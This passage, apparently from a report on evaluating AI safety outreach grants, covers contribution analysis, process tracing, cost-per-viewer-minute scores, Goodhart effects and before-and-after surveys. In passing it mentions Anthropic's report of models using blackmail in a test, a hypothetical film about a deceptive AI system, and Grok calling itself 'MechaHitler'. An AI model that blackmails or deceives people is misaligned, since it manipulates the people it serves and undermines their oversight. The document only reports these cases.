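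Matching can only remove differences that the researchers measured. Suppose 40% of a food film's viewers buy organic food, compared with 30% of matched non-viewers. Even if the film had no effect, an unmeasured difference, such as a recent health scare, could explain the whole gap. If 60% of people who have had a scare buy organic food and 20% of others do, the gap would appear if half the viewers but only a quarter of the non-viewers had had one. That is quite possible, because a health scare gives people a reason to watch a film about food.

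A different problem is that watching the film could have produced some of the 17 traits, such as believing that sustainable agriculture is important or having visited the film's campaign website. If the film persuaded a viewer that sustainable agriculture matters, the researchers would tend to pair that viewer with a non-viewer who already thought so, and the comparison would miss part of the film's effect. The study may therefore understate some effects and overstate others. The respondents also followed a company that makes films about social issues, so the results may not hold for the general public.

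The study's main limitation was that Blakley and colleagues had no answers from before people watched the film, and they wrote that they could not measure "change". USC Annenberg's *Research study finds that a film can have a measurable impact* nevertheless announced that viewers "had significantly changed their eating and food shopping habits". The study's most quotable number, that 84% of viewers said the film had changed their lives, had no comparison group.

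Randomised experiments avoid the selection problem, and natural experiments on broadcasts can come close. In *Effectiveness of a theory informed documentary to reduce consumption of meat*, Mathur and colleagues randomly assigned people to watch a documentary about the harms of eating animal products. Viewers became more likely to say they intended to eat less meat. But when the researchers took steps to stop people from giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted, the film didn't reduce the amount of meat people reported eating. *Food, Inc.* may have done better, but the study of it also relied on self-reported behaviour, without those precautions.

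### MacArthur's media grants

Evaluating a whole programme of media grants is harder still. Nonprofit newsrooms face increasing pressure to show quantifiable results, according to Dataharvest's *Impact 101* (2025), a presentation at a European conference for investigative journalists. Some now plan for results before they publish. Pierre Leibovici of the French newsroom Disclose told GIJN, a global network of investigative journalists, that his team once gave an advocacy group the main findings of a story two weeks before publication. The group's lawyers filed a legal complaint a few days after the story came out. Sharing the findings early makes the story's contribution to the complaint easy to trace, but working this closely with campaigners could weaken a newsroom's editorial independence.

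The MacArthur Foundation's *Journalism and Media Enduring Commitment* (2021) covers a programme that had made 174 grants by June 2020, worth just under $116 million in total and about $670,000 on average. The grants paid for nonprofit reporting, documentaries and other nonfiction storytelling, and "participatory civic media", in which people make media about issues that affect them. MacArthur ultimately wanted to strengthen American democracy. It hired the consultancy FSG to find out whether the programme still had a useful role, whether it was making progress, and whether its theory of change still made sense.

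Much of FSG's evidence about results came from the grantees, who reported growing audiences and described cases in which officials had acted on their work. FSG also examined the grantees' coverage of immigration and the COVID-19 pandemic, and found that it concentrated on people whom other outlets tended to neglect. Grantees consistently said that unrestricted funding had helped them grow, take risks and attract other funders.

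This evidence is useful for answering questions about the grantees themselves. An editor knows whether a flexible grant prevented layoffs, and a researcher can check what a newsroom published. The evidence is much weaker on whether the coverage changed what the public believed or did. Grantees, like arts organisations, have reason to report mainly their successes. A stronger test would compare them with similar organisations that MacArthur considered and turned down.

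There is even less evidence about the programme's effect on democracy. FSG found that American democracy was getting worse over the period and that polarisation was high, so the long-term outcomes had not "been 'achieved' at the national level". It concluded that the theory of change was still valid and that the need for the programme had grown. That could be true, since $116 million is small next to everything else that affects American politics. But national trends don't test the programme if improvement would have counted in its favour and decline doesn't count against it. MacArthur could have asked for a narrower prediction that might fail, such as that people in towns with a funded newsroom would know more about their local government than people in similar towns without one.

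### Judging advocates and spreading bets

The political scientist Steven Teles and the policy researcher Mark Schmitt argue in "The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy" (Stanford Social Innovation Review, 2011) that funders shouldn't expect much from evaluations of single campaigns. Their main example compares two American campaigns, one for health care reform and one for a cap on carbon emissions. Both spent years building coalitions and winning over businesses. Congress passed health care reform in 2010, but the climate bill never reached the Senate floor. The difference may have been mostly luck, so a funder might copy tactics from the health campaign that had nothing to do with its success.

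Suppose excellent advocates win 15% of their campaigns and mediocre ones win 10%, and a funder thinks a group is equally likely to be either. One win raises the probability that the group is excellent from 50% to 60%, while one loss lowers it to 49%. Since most campaigns lose, the funder will usually learn almost nothing from a single result.

Teles and Schmitt also distrust interim goals. Passing a weak law can satisfy politicians that they have dealt with a problem and alert opponents, even though it may look like progress. Tactics also become less effective once everyone uses them, as happened with flooding Congress with phone calls. An AI safety funder who rewards letters to representatives should expect the same decline.

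In "The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy", Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt recommend that funders support many different strategies, accept that most will fail, and judge the whole set of grants over as long a period as possible. This resembles hits-based giving, in which a funder hopes that a few large successes will make up for many failures. They also recommend evaluating advocates instead of individual acts of advocacy, by reading a group's work, watching how it adapts when its plans fail, and finding out whether policymakers and other advocates take it seriously. Some signs of quality can look like weaknesses in a standard report. For example, a group that keeps losing its young staff to more prominent organisations may be training people for the whole field.

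Some AI funders already work partly in this way. The European AI & Society Fund says in *5 lessons from our grantmaking and field building to take into 2026* (2026) that it gives some groups unrestricted money because many of their victories in court and in advocacy took years of continuous work.

One objection is that this approach rewards reputation, because well-connected people, when asked whom they respect, will often name other well-connected people. Teles and Schmitt partly concede this, writing that rivals may judge each other too harshly and friends too generously, and that every advocate has reasons to exaggerate. But they believe that people in a policy network generally know who does good work.

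Their own examples give reason for doubt. They praise MoveOn, an American campaign group that asked its members for many small actions, and note that it met with scepticism for years after its founding in 1998. A funder who relied on its reputation would have missed it. A funder who spread grants across many groups could have included it, but only with some other way of finding promising groups that insiders disliked. The article also offers little systematic evidence that trained judgment works. Levine's generally admiring post, *how to evaluate advocacy*, describes it as "largely free of data and citations" and based on experience.

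Luck also makes it harder for evaluators to develop good judgment. In a 2009 paper on expert intuition, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded that people develop reliable intuitions only where events follow regular patterns and where they get good feedback on their judgments. Teles and Schmitt describe politics as chaotic, with results that may take decades. Over a career in such a field, a grantmaker could become more confident without becoming more accurate. In Firetail's *A shield not a sword*, a later interview with Teles and Schmitt, Teles says that people "almost always overinterpret moments of political success", which presumably applies to experienced grantmakers too.

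The objection is strong against using reputation as a measure, but weaker against reading a group's work or watching how it responds to a setback. A funder can also check how much its reputation scores depend on personal ties by collecting ratings from a group's friends, its competitors, and unconnected people who have read its work with the name removed. If the unconnected readers rank groups in much the same order as the friends and competitors do, reputation is probably tracking quality. If they don't, the funder should give the friends' and competitors' opinions less weight. This check matters in AI safety because the field is small, and grantmakers and grantees often know each other.

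Open calls would help outsiders by bringing in groups that a funder's contacts wouldn't have suggested. The European AI & Society Fund received 325 proposals for one set of grants, and about three-quarters came from social justice organisations whose main work wasn't technology. A fixed list of questions would also help outsiders by making judgments easier to compare. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Assessing Advocacy* describes a framework, meant to supplement expert judgment, for rating a project on nine conditions, including good timing and effective champions.

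### Contribution analysis

Funders sometimes need to know whether one film helped change one law. The Canadian evaluator John Mayne developed *contribution analysis* for cases where an experiment is impossible and a result has many causes. The evaluator judges whether it is reasonable to believe that a project contributed to the result, given the evidence and the other explanations. If Congress passed the bill requiring outside testing, a funder could apply the six steps in Mayne's 2008 guide to the $150,000 film about a deceptive AI system.

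1. **State the question.** The funder asks whether the film helped the bill to pass, since no film could plausibly have passed it alone.
2. **Write the theory of change, with its weak points and rivals.** Viewers write letters, staff notice them, and representatives support the bill. Rival explanations include professional lobbying and news of an AI accident.
3. **Gather existing evidence.** The funder has 300 letters, the dates on which representatives declared their support, and the press coverage.
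4. **Write the contribution story and look for gaps.** The House of Representatives has 435 members, so the film produced less than one letter for each. Unless the letters were concentrated in a few important districts, that part of the story is weak.
5. **Look for more evidence where the story is weak.** The evaluator interviews staff who worked on the bill, including some who opposed it.
6. **Revise the story.** Perhaps the letters made no difference, but an aide saw the film and showed it to the committee's chair.

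The method is cheap, and it forces a grantee to consider other explanations. But it doesn't show how much the film contributed. Ten organisations could each write a convincing story about the same bill, and their funders could together claim several times the credit that exists. The evaluator also has to decide what counts as convincing, and a good writer can make a persuasive story out of weak evidence.

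### Process tracing

*Process tracing* is a stricter way to test one link in such a story. The evaluator states a claim about how something happened, works out what traces those events would have left, and looks for them. For each trace, the evaluator mainly asks how likely it would be if the claim were false. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera described four kinds of test in 1997. The examples below concern the claim that the film led a senator's staff to add the testing requirement to the bill.

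| Test | Trace | If the evaluator finds it | If the evaluator doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | The senator's office received some of the letters | The claim is slightly more likely | The claim is slightly less likely |
| Hoop | The requirement first appears in a draft written after the film's release | The claim remains possible | The claim is almost certainly false |
| Smoking gun | The person who drafted the requirement says in an email that the idea came from the film | The claim is almost certainly true | Little changes |
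| Doubly decisive | A complete drafting record names the film as the source of the requirement | The claim is true and its rivals are false | If the record names another source, the claim is false |

A story from Doc Society shows the value of the hoop test. On the afternoon that *Transgender, at War and in Love* appeared in 2015, the US Air Force made it harder to discharge transgender personnel. The film's co-director, Fiona Dawson, was sure the directive had taken more than a few hours to write, but thought the film might have sped it up. Dated drafts could show whether work on the directive began before the film appeared, but probably not whether the film sped it up.

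Most traces are less decisive than an email naming the film, but a funder can weigh them using Bayes' rule. Suppose the funder starts with a 30% probability that the film influenced the bill, and the evaluator then finds a staff memo citing the film. The memo isn't proof, because staff sometimes cite a film to support a decision they have already made. The funder estimates that such a memo would be four times as likely to exist if the film had influenced the bill (40%) as if it hadn't (10%).

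odds after = odds before × (chance of the trace if the claim is true ÷ chance if it is false)

Before the memo is considered, the odds that the film influenced the bill are 30 to 70, or about 0.43. Multiplying by four gives odds of 1.71, and dividing 1.71 by 2.71 gives a probability of about 63%. This is easier to see with 100 similar bills. The film would have influenced 30 of them, and 12 of those would have a memo. Of the other 70, seven would have one. The film would therefore have influenced 12 of the 19 bills with a memo, or about 63%.

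The probability depends heavily on how much more likely the funder thinks the memo would be if the influence were real. If the memo were only twice as likely, the probability would be 46%, and if it were ten times as likely, 81%. A funder should calculate the probability for a range of these values. It should also be willing to lower its estimate. If the evaluator had looked for the memo and found nothing, the probability would have fallen from 30% to 22%.

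Grantees can bias the result of this method without inventing evidence. Suppose ten offices worked on the bill, and each independently had a 40% chance of writing a memo citing the film if the film influenced the bill, and a 10% chance if it didn't. The grantee searches all ten offices, finds two memos and sends them to the funder. If the funder multiplies the odds by four for each memo, the probability that the film influenced the bill rises to 87%.

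But eight offices had no such memo, and each missing memo should multiply the odds by two-thirds (60% ÷ 90%). Including them lowers the probability to 21%, which is less than it was before the search. If the film had influenced the bill, about four offices should have cited it. Only two did, which is closer to the one expected by chance.

Evidence is also selective when a film team saves every enthusiastic email but doesn't record the screenings that produced none, or when a grantee chooses which of several bills to write about after seeing which one passed. To prevent this, the funder and the evaluator can agree on a list of records and interviews before the search begins, and write down how likely each piece of evidence would be with and without the film's influence. Someone other than the grantee should then search for the evidence and report what they didn't find as well as what they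 did. If a grantee has already sent in a favourable memo, the funder can still ask where else it looked.

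## Counting views, hours and actions per dollar

Tracing one film's influence on one bill can take weeks of interviews. A funder comparing ten video channels needs a quicker method, and video platforms provide free figures for views and viewing time. In September 2025, Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen tried to turn those figures into a ranking in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* Chen works at the funding site Manifund, and Abramovitch gives out grants through it. They wanted an AI safety equivalent of GiveWell, which publishes its estimates of what global health charities achieve per dollar so that donors can check the assumptions and substitute their own.

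### How the score works

Their unit is the quality-adjusted viewer-minute (QAVM):

QAVM = views × video length × share watched × audience × fidelity × alignment

The first three terms multiply to the total time people spent watching. The other three are the funder's own judgments about that time.

| Factor | What a score of 1 means | Usual range |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | The average viewer matters as much as a person picked at random from the whole world | 0.1 to 100, mostly 1 to 10 |
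| Fidelity | A minute gets the message across as well as a minute of an average Robert Miles video | 0.01 to 10 |
| Alignment | The message is exactly the one the funder most wants people to hear | −1 to 1 |

Miles has made YouTube videos about AI safety for about ten years. A fidelity score of 0.25 means that the funder values four minutes of a video as much as one minute of Miles's. A funder who most wants viewers to change careers might give an alignment score of 0.5 to a video that calls for a pause in AI development, and −1 to one that calls for the fastest possible development. The audience score has no real upper limit, and Abramovitch suggests that an audience of only the US president might deserve a billion.

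The imagined $150,000 film about a deceptive AI system had 800,000 views averaging 4.5 minutes, which is 3.6 million viewer-minutes, or 24 per dollar. A funder who scores it 6 for audience, 0.5 for fidelity and 1 for alignment multiplies 24 by the product of those scores, 3, and gets 72 QAVM per dollar. Another funder scores it 3, 0.3 and 0.5, for a product of 0.45, and gets about 11. Neither funder has made a mistake, and both sets of scores are within the usual ranges.

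Abramovitch counted creators' time as a cost along with their expenses, because an unpaid creator could be earning money elsewhere. Drew Spartz's channel, AI Species, had spent $100,000, and Abramovitch added another $100,000 for a year of Spartz's time. Abramovitch then subtracted any income from advertising and sponsors. The podcast Cognitive Revolution had cost about $750,000 over two years and earned $500,000, so its net cost was about $250,000. This makes sense for a donor who only has to cover the shortfall, but it produces strange results when a channel nearly breaks even. If the podcast had earned $740,000 from the same audience, its score would have been 25 times as high. Abramovitch acknowledged that a podcast with this much income "somewhat breaks my formulas".

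Good channels delivered 150 to 300 quality-adjusted viewer-minutes (QAVM) per dollar, or 2.5 to 5 quality-adjusted hours. Abramovitch compared this with three ways of buying attention directly. Paying people the world's average income, about $6 an hour, to watch videos would buy 10 viewer-minutes per dollar. Promoting an existing video on YouTube costs about 3 cents for 15 seconds of viewing, or 8 viewer-minutes per dollar. A 30-second Super Bowl advertisement costs $8 million and reaches 120 million Americans, which is also about 8 viewer-minutes per dollar, or 24 QAVM with an audience score of 3.

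This apparently large gap is between figures that aren't quite comparable. The channels' scores include all three quality weights, while the Super Bowl figure includes only one and the other two advertising figures include none. On the other hand, the advertising figures leave out the cost of producing the ads. The channels' scores are also averages over past spending, so they don't measure what a funder's next dollar would buy.

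### Corrections from creators

Creators and other readers soon pointed out errors, many in comments on the Effective Altruism Forum version of the post, *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*. The biggest dispute involved Michaël Trazzi, who posts interview clips on TikTok and longer interviews on his YouTube channel, The Inside View. Trazzi said the analysis had counted only about a tenth of the TikTok clips' real viewing time and had put their cost at $24,000, when the grant had so far paid for four weeks at $2,000. With both corrections, the score rose from 18 to 389 per dollar.

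Abramovitch rejected the second correction. He argued that Trazzi had been posting for 13 weeks, partly unpaid, so the true cost at $2,000 a week was $26,000. If unpaid weeks were left out, creators could improve their scores for a while by not paying themselves. Trazzi accepted the $26,000 for the sake of argument, added up 4.15 million minutes of viewing, and got 160 minutes per dollar.

Trazzi had first described the 18 and the 389 as QAVM per dollar, but 4.15 million minutes divided by $26,000 is 160 minutes per dollar before any quality weights. Abramovitch's combined weight for the TikTok clips was 0.1. Trazzi's was about 1, after another commenter persuaded him that his fidelity score was too high. The corrected result is 16 QAVM per dollar with Abramovitch's weights and about 160 with Trazzi's. Better data corrected the viewing time, but more viewing data can't settle the tenfold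 disagreement about how much that time was worth.

The original error arose because Abramovitch asked for viewing time, received a view count, and multiplied it by the average length of a clip and an assumed share watched. Trazzi replied that TikTok offers no easy way to get total viewing time, and that the request came on the day Abramovitch planned to publish. Chen explained that he and Abramovitch together had about a quarter of one person's working time for the project and preferred to publish quickly and correct mistakes in public. That is a reasonable way to start a discussion, but a funder should wait for the viewing-time data before cutting someone's grant.

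The estimates for podcasts, by contrast, were probably too high. Where creators hadn't supplied their own figures, Abramovitch assumed that people watched 33% of each video. Viewers watched an average of 12% of Trazzi's most viewed podcasts, which suggests that estimates for other podcasts were almost three times too high. For the Future of Life Institute's podcast, Abramovitch had used all 17 million views on the institute's YouTube channel. Trazzi found that about 1 million of those were for the podcast and about 12 million were for three films on nuclear war and autonomous weapons.

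Miles thought his score was far too low. His channel had 46 million minutes of viewing, not the estimated 32 million, and the estimate left out roughly 97 million more from his appearances on Computerphile, a popular computer science channel. He had also received only about $300,000 in grants, not the assumed cost of $1 million. Miles concluded that the analysis had understated his cost-effectiveness by a factor of 12.5 to 14.8. Chen replied that the $1 million was meant to include the value of unpaid time. It is also debatable how much of an established channel's viewing to credit to the guest, as with ControlAI's SciShow episode.

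Chen had been more confident in the ranking than in any single score. The corrections weaken the case for trusting the ranking. An error that affected every channel equally would not have changed it, but these errors raised some channels' scores by a factor of ten and lowered others by a factor of three.

Some podcasters buy views, which can inflate viewer-minutes per dollar when viewing time is estimated rather than measured. Abramovitch argued that buying views is fine because the costs include the price of the advertisements, and that is true when viewing time is measured. But for an hour-long podcast, the estimate counts 20 minutes every time YouTube plays it as an advertisement. At 3 cents a view, that comes to 667 viewer-minutes per dollar, more than any good channel achieves. If people actually watch for 15 seconds, the true figure is about 8. Trazzi suggested looking for podcasts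 with suspiciously few likes, such as 50 likes on 20,000 views.

### Where the audience weights came from

Abramovitch gave Miles's audience a weight of 12 and Rational Animations' audience a weight of 4. The difference came largely from informal conversations with about 50 people. Four were acquaintances who worked in AI safety, and the rest were mostly people Abramovitch met at Mox, a San Francisco venue, and at a social event called Taco Tuesday. Everyone named Miles first when asked about AI safety YouTubers, and three people said they worked in the field because of his videos.

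Three careers are a striking result for a channel of that size, but the conversations were mostly with people already close to the field. They show which channel those people remember, and very little about the average viewer. Trazzi pointed out that Miles was for years almost the only person making such videos, and is one of the few who show their faces in them. A fairer test would be to ask everyone who entered the field in a given year which videos they had watched beforehand, and compare the answers with each channel's audience size.

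Raising the weight for Rational Animations to 12 would have tripled its score, but the channel also ranked eighth before any weighting. Abramovitch attributed that rank to its cost of about $4.4 million, which was more than all the other channels cost combined.

Other measures of audience quality are easier to check but have their own faults. Abramovitch considered using income, which would give the average American a weight of about 7 but would rank a property developer in Miami above a penniless computer science student at MIT. Spartz suggested using the price advertisers pay to reach an audience. Advertisers have money at stake, but they want customers, and a good customer for a mattress company isn't necessarily a good recruit for AI safety.

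A Berkeley economics student later sought $14,800 on Manifund to test the framework against human judgments. The student planned to hold eight watch parties with ten people each, and to have trained raters score the accuracy of about 50 videos and the depth of reflection in their comments. The study could show whether long viewing times go with understanding, but it couldn't show much about ordinary audiences, because people paid $40 an hour to watch a video in a university room behave differently from people scrolling through YouTube.

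### Whether the hundredth minute matters as much as the first

The score counts a person's hundredth minute of viewing the same as their first. Michael Dickens objected in the comments that the hundredth probably matters far less, so the score overrates long videos. He used the original data to re-rank the channels by views per dollar. Trazzi's TikTok clips came first with 217, followed by 80,000 Hours' AI in Context with 36, AI Species with 35, Miles with 7 and Rational Animations with 5.

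Abramovitch replied by asking when anyone had ever taken action because of a video of a minute or less, compared with a ten-minute video, a podcast or a book. He accepted that later minutes were worth somewhat less, but thought the difference was small enough to ignore.

Another commenter's example makes the disagreement easier to measure. Would it be better for 100 million people to watch a two-minute introduction or for 4 million to watch an hour? Abramovitch wasn't sure, but felt fairly confident of choosing the hour if 5 or 6 million people watched it. That makes an hour worth at least 17 to 20 two-minute views, where strict proportion would make it worth 30. Dickens suggested valuing each view by the logarithm of its minutes. With one minute added, so that a view of no length has no value, the calculation is:

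ln(1 + 60) ÷ ln(1 + 2) = 4.11 ÷ 1.10 = 3.7

On this scale, an hour of viewing is worth only 3.7 two-minute views, so about 27 million people would have to watch the full hour to match the short introduction.

Abramovitch's question is weaker than it sounds, because someone who sits through a 100-minute podcast was probably interested already. His position has some support from sponsors' prices, which Spartz put at 10 to 100 times less for a short-form view than for a long-form one. Those prices are roughly in line with viewing time, since someone who watches ten minutes of a long video spends 20 times as long as someone who watches a 30-second clip. But sponsors are paying to sell products, which isn't a safety funder's goal.

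A funder who wants more people to have heard of AI risk should probably side with Dickens, and one who wants recruits should lean towards Abramovitch. Neither funder can tell from a platform's totals whether 100 minutes came from one person or from 100 people. In practice, funders should rank the channels both ways. AI Species did well on both rankings, so a funder could support it without deciding who is right.

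### What a hit video costs per hour

80,000 Hours' AI in Context channel released two long videos in 2025. One told the story of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI progress ends in disaster, and the other covered Elon Musk's chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". 80,000 Hours calculated the cost per *engagement hour*, which is one hour that one person spends watching, listening to or reading the material.

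| | *AI 2027* video | MechaHitler video |
|---|---|---|
| Cost, including staff time | about $160,000 | about $174,000 |
| Views by December 2025 | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Engagement hours | 1.4 million | 419,000 |
| Reported cost per engagement hour | $0.11 | $0.39 |
| Cost per reading-equivalent hour, at 1/3 | $0.33 | $1.17 |
| Cost per reading-equivalent hour, at 1/30 | $3.30 | $11.70 |
| Cost per reading-equivalent hour, at 1/300 | $33 | $117 |

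The last three rows convert video hours into hours spent reading the 80,000 Hours website. 80,000 Hours thought a video hour might be worth between a third and a three-hundredth of a reading hour. Video viewers are a less selected group and probably pay less attention than readers, though they are less likely to have found 80,000 Hours without the video. The value chosen within that range can change the cost a hundredfold. Uncertainty about spending matters far less. The September comparison valued staff time lower and put the first video's cost at $126,000, which would reduce $0.11 only to $0.09.

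Even on the most pessimistic figure, 80,000 Hours considered the *AI 2027* video to be among the cheaper of its worthwhile programmes. In its review of 2023 to mid-2025, the organisation reported spending $10.38 million in 2024 for 578,733 engagement hours, or about $18 each. The comparison is rough because the money also paid for career advice and a job board, which produce benefits that engagement hours don't capture. On these figures, the video is more cost-effective than that average only if an hour spent watching it is worth more than about 1/160 of an average hour with the organisation's other material.

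The low cost also depended on the first video getting far more than the 15,000 to 50,000 views the team had expected. At 50,000 views and the same average viewing time, each hour watched would have cost about $20. A funder deciding in advance would have had to weigh that figure, with some allowance for the chance of the video doing much better.

The video team had no measure of its final results. It didn't know much about who was watching or whether the videos changed what they did, and it was still working out what to ask viewers to do. One commenter on the QAVM post likened viewer-minutes to the number of bed nets a charity hands out, whereas donors care about cases of malaria prevented. Malaria charities can draw on trials that link nets to cases prevented, but the nearest equivalent for videos would be an experiment on attitudes, followed by a check on whether people acted.

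### Counting what viewers do

When a video includes a call to action, a funder can count the actions viewers take as well as the time they spend watching. Trazzi's favourite example is a video in which the YouTube channel Siliconversations urged viewers to email their representatives about AI. It led to 2,000 or more emails from at most 80,000 views, or at least one email for every 40 views. Staff at ControlAI, which provided the emailing tool, told Trazzi that its collaboration with Rational Animations led to far fewer emails. That video had 1.4 million views, so even 2,000 emails would have been only one for every 700 views.

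A funder counting views would have preferred the Rational Animations video by about 18 to 1, while a funder counting emails would have chosen the Siliconversations video. Trazzi thinks this is because Siliconversations made the emails the whole point of its video, while Rational Animations discussed AI risk in general. Trazzi has since suggested multiplying quality-adjusted views by the share of viewers who act. That formula gives a video with no call to action a score of zero, even if it leads someone towards a research career. Trazzi recognises this problem and notes that a career change may take years.

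Counting emails also leaves out what they achieve. *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote* (Bergan, 2015) describes an experiment in which researchers randomly assigned Michigan legislators to receive about 22, 33 or 65 calls, or none, from constituents who supported a bill against bullying in schools. Legislators assigned to receive calls were 11 to 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill, but more calls had no additional effect. A funder counting calls would have scored the 65-call group about three times as high as the 22-call group for the same result. The experiment was too small to rule out some benefit from extra calls, and the bill wasn't very controversial, so the same number of calls might do less on a prominent issue.

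A message's effect also depends on who receives it. Dickens estimates in *Writing Your Representatives* that 19,000 messages would give a campaign a 1% chance of changing the outcome of a vote in the US Congress. At that rate, the imagined film's 300 letters would have about a 1 in 6,300 chance of changing the outcome. For the Michigan legislature, Dickens estimates that 17,000 messages would be enough to change an outcome, which makes a message there about a hundred times as powerful. Both estimates come from a model built on two experiments with one bill each, and the Congress estimate requires a long extrapolation from state politics. The gap is still a good reason not to add up messages to different legislatures as if they had equal effect.

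ControlAI's British campaign shows how counting actions can draw attention to the wrong activity. By May 2026, 125 members of Britain's national and devolved legislatures had signed its statement on superintelligence. Supporters had sent more than 10,000 emails, but in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, lgonza and a co-author estimate that these directly produced only 5 to 10 of the signatures, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. Most of the rest came from briefings by about three full-time staff, who won over roughly half the politicians they met. The overall success rate should be treated with some caution, because both writers belong to a group that works with ControlAI and much of their data came from the campaign itself, but they had no obvious reason to understate the effect of the emails.

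### Paying creators by the metric

Any of these measures becomes less reliable once money depends on it. This is an example of Goodhart's law, usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Abramovitch was "slightly worried" about this effect on his own framework.

Suppose a funder pays creators for viewer-minutes and estimates these as views × length × 33%. A twelve-minute film with 800,000 views earns credit for about 3.2 million minutes. If the makers stretch it to 24 minutes and it gets the same number of views, the credit doubles, even if nobody watches the second half. The funder could prevent this by measuring actual viewing time. But the makers could still earn more credit by producing long conversations for people who already agree with them, because committed fans will watch for hours.

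Paying for views rewards creators for getting clicks. AI in Context makes dozens of thumbnail images for each video, most of them after launch, according to *How AI in Context approaches thumbnails*. That is sensible if the video matches its thumbnail, but a creator paid by the view has less reason to make sure it does. Spartz's switch from "blackmail" to "murder" in a title shows how much one word can affect views.

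The definition of a view can also change during a contract. Since 24 August 2026, YouTube (2026) has counted a view from the first frame, even when a video starts playing because someone's cursor is resting on it. Views that meet the old standard, which required someone to click on the video or watch past the first few seconds, are now called "engaged views". YouTube still uses these to decide what creators earn, so public view counts will rise while payments don't (PPC Land, *YouTube counts views from the first frame across all formats*). A funder who pays by the public count would be paying for people who scrolled past, and one who compares a 2025 video with a 2027 video would see apparent growth caused by the new definition. Contracts should specify engaged views or, better, measured watch time.

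Creators already work under platform targets. From February 2027, YouTube will share advertising revenue from Shorts, its short videos, only with channels that have had 10 million qualifying Shorts views in the past 90 days. New channels will need 8,000 qualifying watch hours in a year or 20 million Shorts views in 90 days to earn from advertising at all. A creator with 9.5 million Shorts views has a strong reason to make whatever is popular that week to reach 10 million. A grant paid by the view would add to that pressure, but one that pays for the work itself could relieve it and would let the creator make a careful video that fewer people click on.

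Paying for actions has the same weakness. A creator who earns $5 for each email people send to a representative will look for those most willing to send one, including people who sent one last month, and will make sending it as quick as possible. The number of emails goes up, but politicians learn less from each one about what voters care about.

Funders can still ask for a creator's full viewing data, pay a fixed sum agreed in advance, and use the figures to decide which projects need a closer look. Commercial advertisers, who spend far more on creators, haven't found a better formula. The Interactive Advertising Bureau, a trade body, reports in *As Is Measurement Landscape in the Creator Economy* (2026) that advertisers still rely on each platform's separate figures and on inconsistent ways of valuing creators, and misallocate money as a result.

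### Why 80,000 Hours cut its advertising

80,000 Hours has tested its advertising against a result closer to its final goal. Over two and a half years, it spent $4.8 million on social media ads and sponsorships of YouTube creators, and the results generally met or exceeded its expectations. Newsletter subscribers doubled from about 279,000 at the end of 2022 to 563,000 at the end of 2024, and annual website visits rose from 4.6 million to 6.6 million.

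But 80,000 Hours ultimately wants people to change careers, and most subscribers will never do so because of it. In the second quarter of 2025 it analysed its advertising and found that attracting especially promising users cost more than hoped. It decided to cut its marketing budget from about $3 million a year to $1 million. It kept giving away books, which nothing in the analysis counted against, and put more effort into material that people find without advertising, starting with video.

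Newsletter growth then slowed and website visits fell, mainly because of the cuts, according to 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update*. A funder watching only those two numbers would have thought the organisation was doing worse. The change might still prove to be a mistake, since 80,000 Hours knew little about who was watching its new videos and had moved away from a channel it had at least studied. A small team still does paid marketing and has been working on better ways to measure the results.

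## Measuring changed minds with surveys and experiments

The simplest way for a funder to find out whether outreach changed anyone's mind is to ask an audience the same questions before and after an event. Newsletter sign-ups and viewing hours can't show this. This was done in March 2026 at a Harvard book talk by Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligent AI would cause human extinction. About 180 people came. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, then talked for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics teacher who raised common objections. The audience asked questions at the end.

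### Asking an audience twice

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of attendees before and after the event. They used their phones to choose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI, if companies develop it largely unimpeded, will cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. Among the 89 people whose two answers could be matched, the mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it, and 54 didn't change it.

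The average estimate rose most among people who had heard the least about the subject. It rose by 12 percentage points among the 15 people who had previously heard a little, by 10 points among the 31 who had heard a moderate amount, and by 3 points among the 32 who had heard a great deal. It fell by 4 points among the 10 self-described experts, but only two of them changed their answers.

The study had no control group of similar people who answered both surveys without hearing the talk. This matters less than it would in a survey repeated months later, because little else could have changed people's views of AI within about an hour. A bigger concern is that the audience had just heard a speaker argue for a high number, and some may have felt expected to give one. Anonymous answers reduce that pressure but don't remove it. When Mathur and colleagues guarded against it in their study of a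 documentary about meat, they found no effect on what people reported eating.

The audience was also unusual. Before Soares spoke, the median answer was in the 40–60% range, whereas AI researchers answering a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. Half the attendees aren't in the matched results. Forty people completed only the first survey, and if none of them changed their minds, the average rise among everyone who took that survey would be 4.4 points instead of 6.4.

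Nobody surveyed the audience again a week or a month later. Soares, who gave the talk, co-wrote the study, and Kestin moderated the event. They acknowledge the self-selected audience and the social pressure, but a funder should still prefer an evaluator who wasn't on the stage. When an event has more applicants than seats, the organisers can assign them by lottery and have someone else survey both the winners and the losers a month later.

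Other early tests of AI risk messages had similar weaknesses. The Existential Risk Observatory's *AI x-risk in the news* measured people's concern on a 0–10 scale before and after they saw news articles or videos. In a pilot by Wilson, 79% of participants said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks after about three minutes with educational material. This is weaker evidence than before-and-after ratings because participants had to judge how much they had changed. The 84% of *Food, Inc.* viewers who said the film had changed their lives made the same kind of judgment.

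### What a comparison group reveals

A randomised experiment assigns people by chance to see the material or not, so later differences between the groups can be attributed to the material. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) used one to test the common complaint that phrases such as "the model thinks" mislead the public by making software sound human.

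The researchers recruited 900 Americans without a background in computer science, paid them $16.50 each, and analysed 815 responses. Four groups read neutral articles about either recommendation systems or the models behind chatbots, written with or without human-sounding language. A fifth group read a packet of seven to eight pages warning about AI's dangers. It combined excerpts from a paper on catastrophic risks, a news story about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and Anthropic's report on models that used blackmail in a test.

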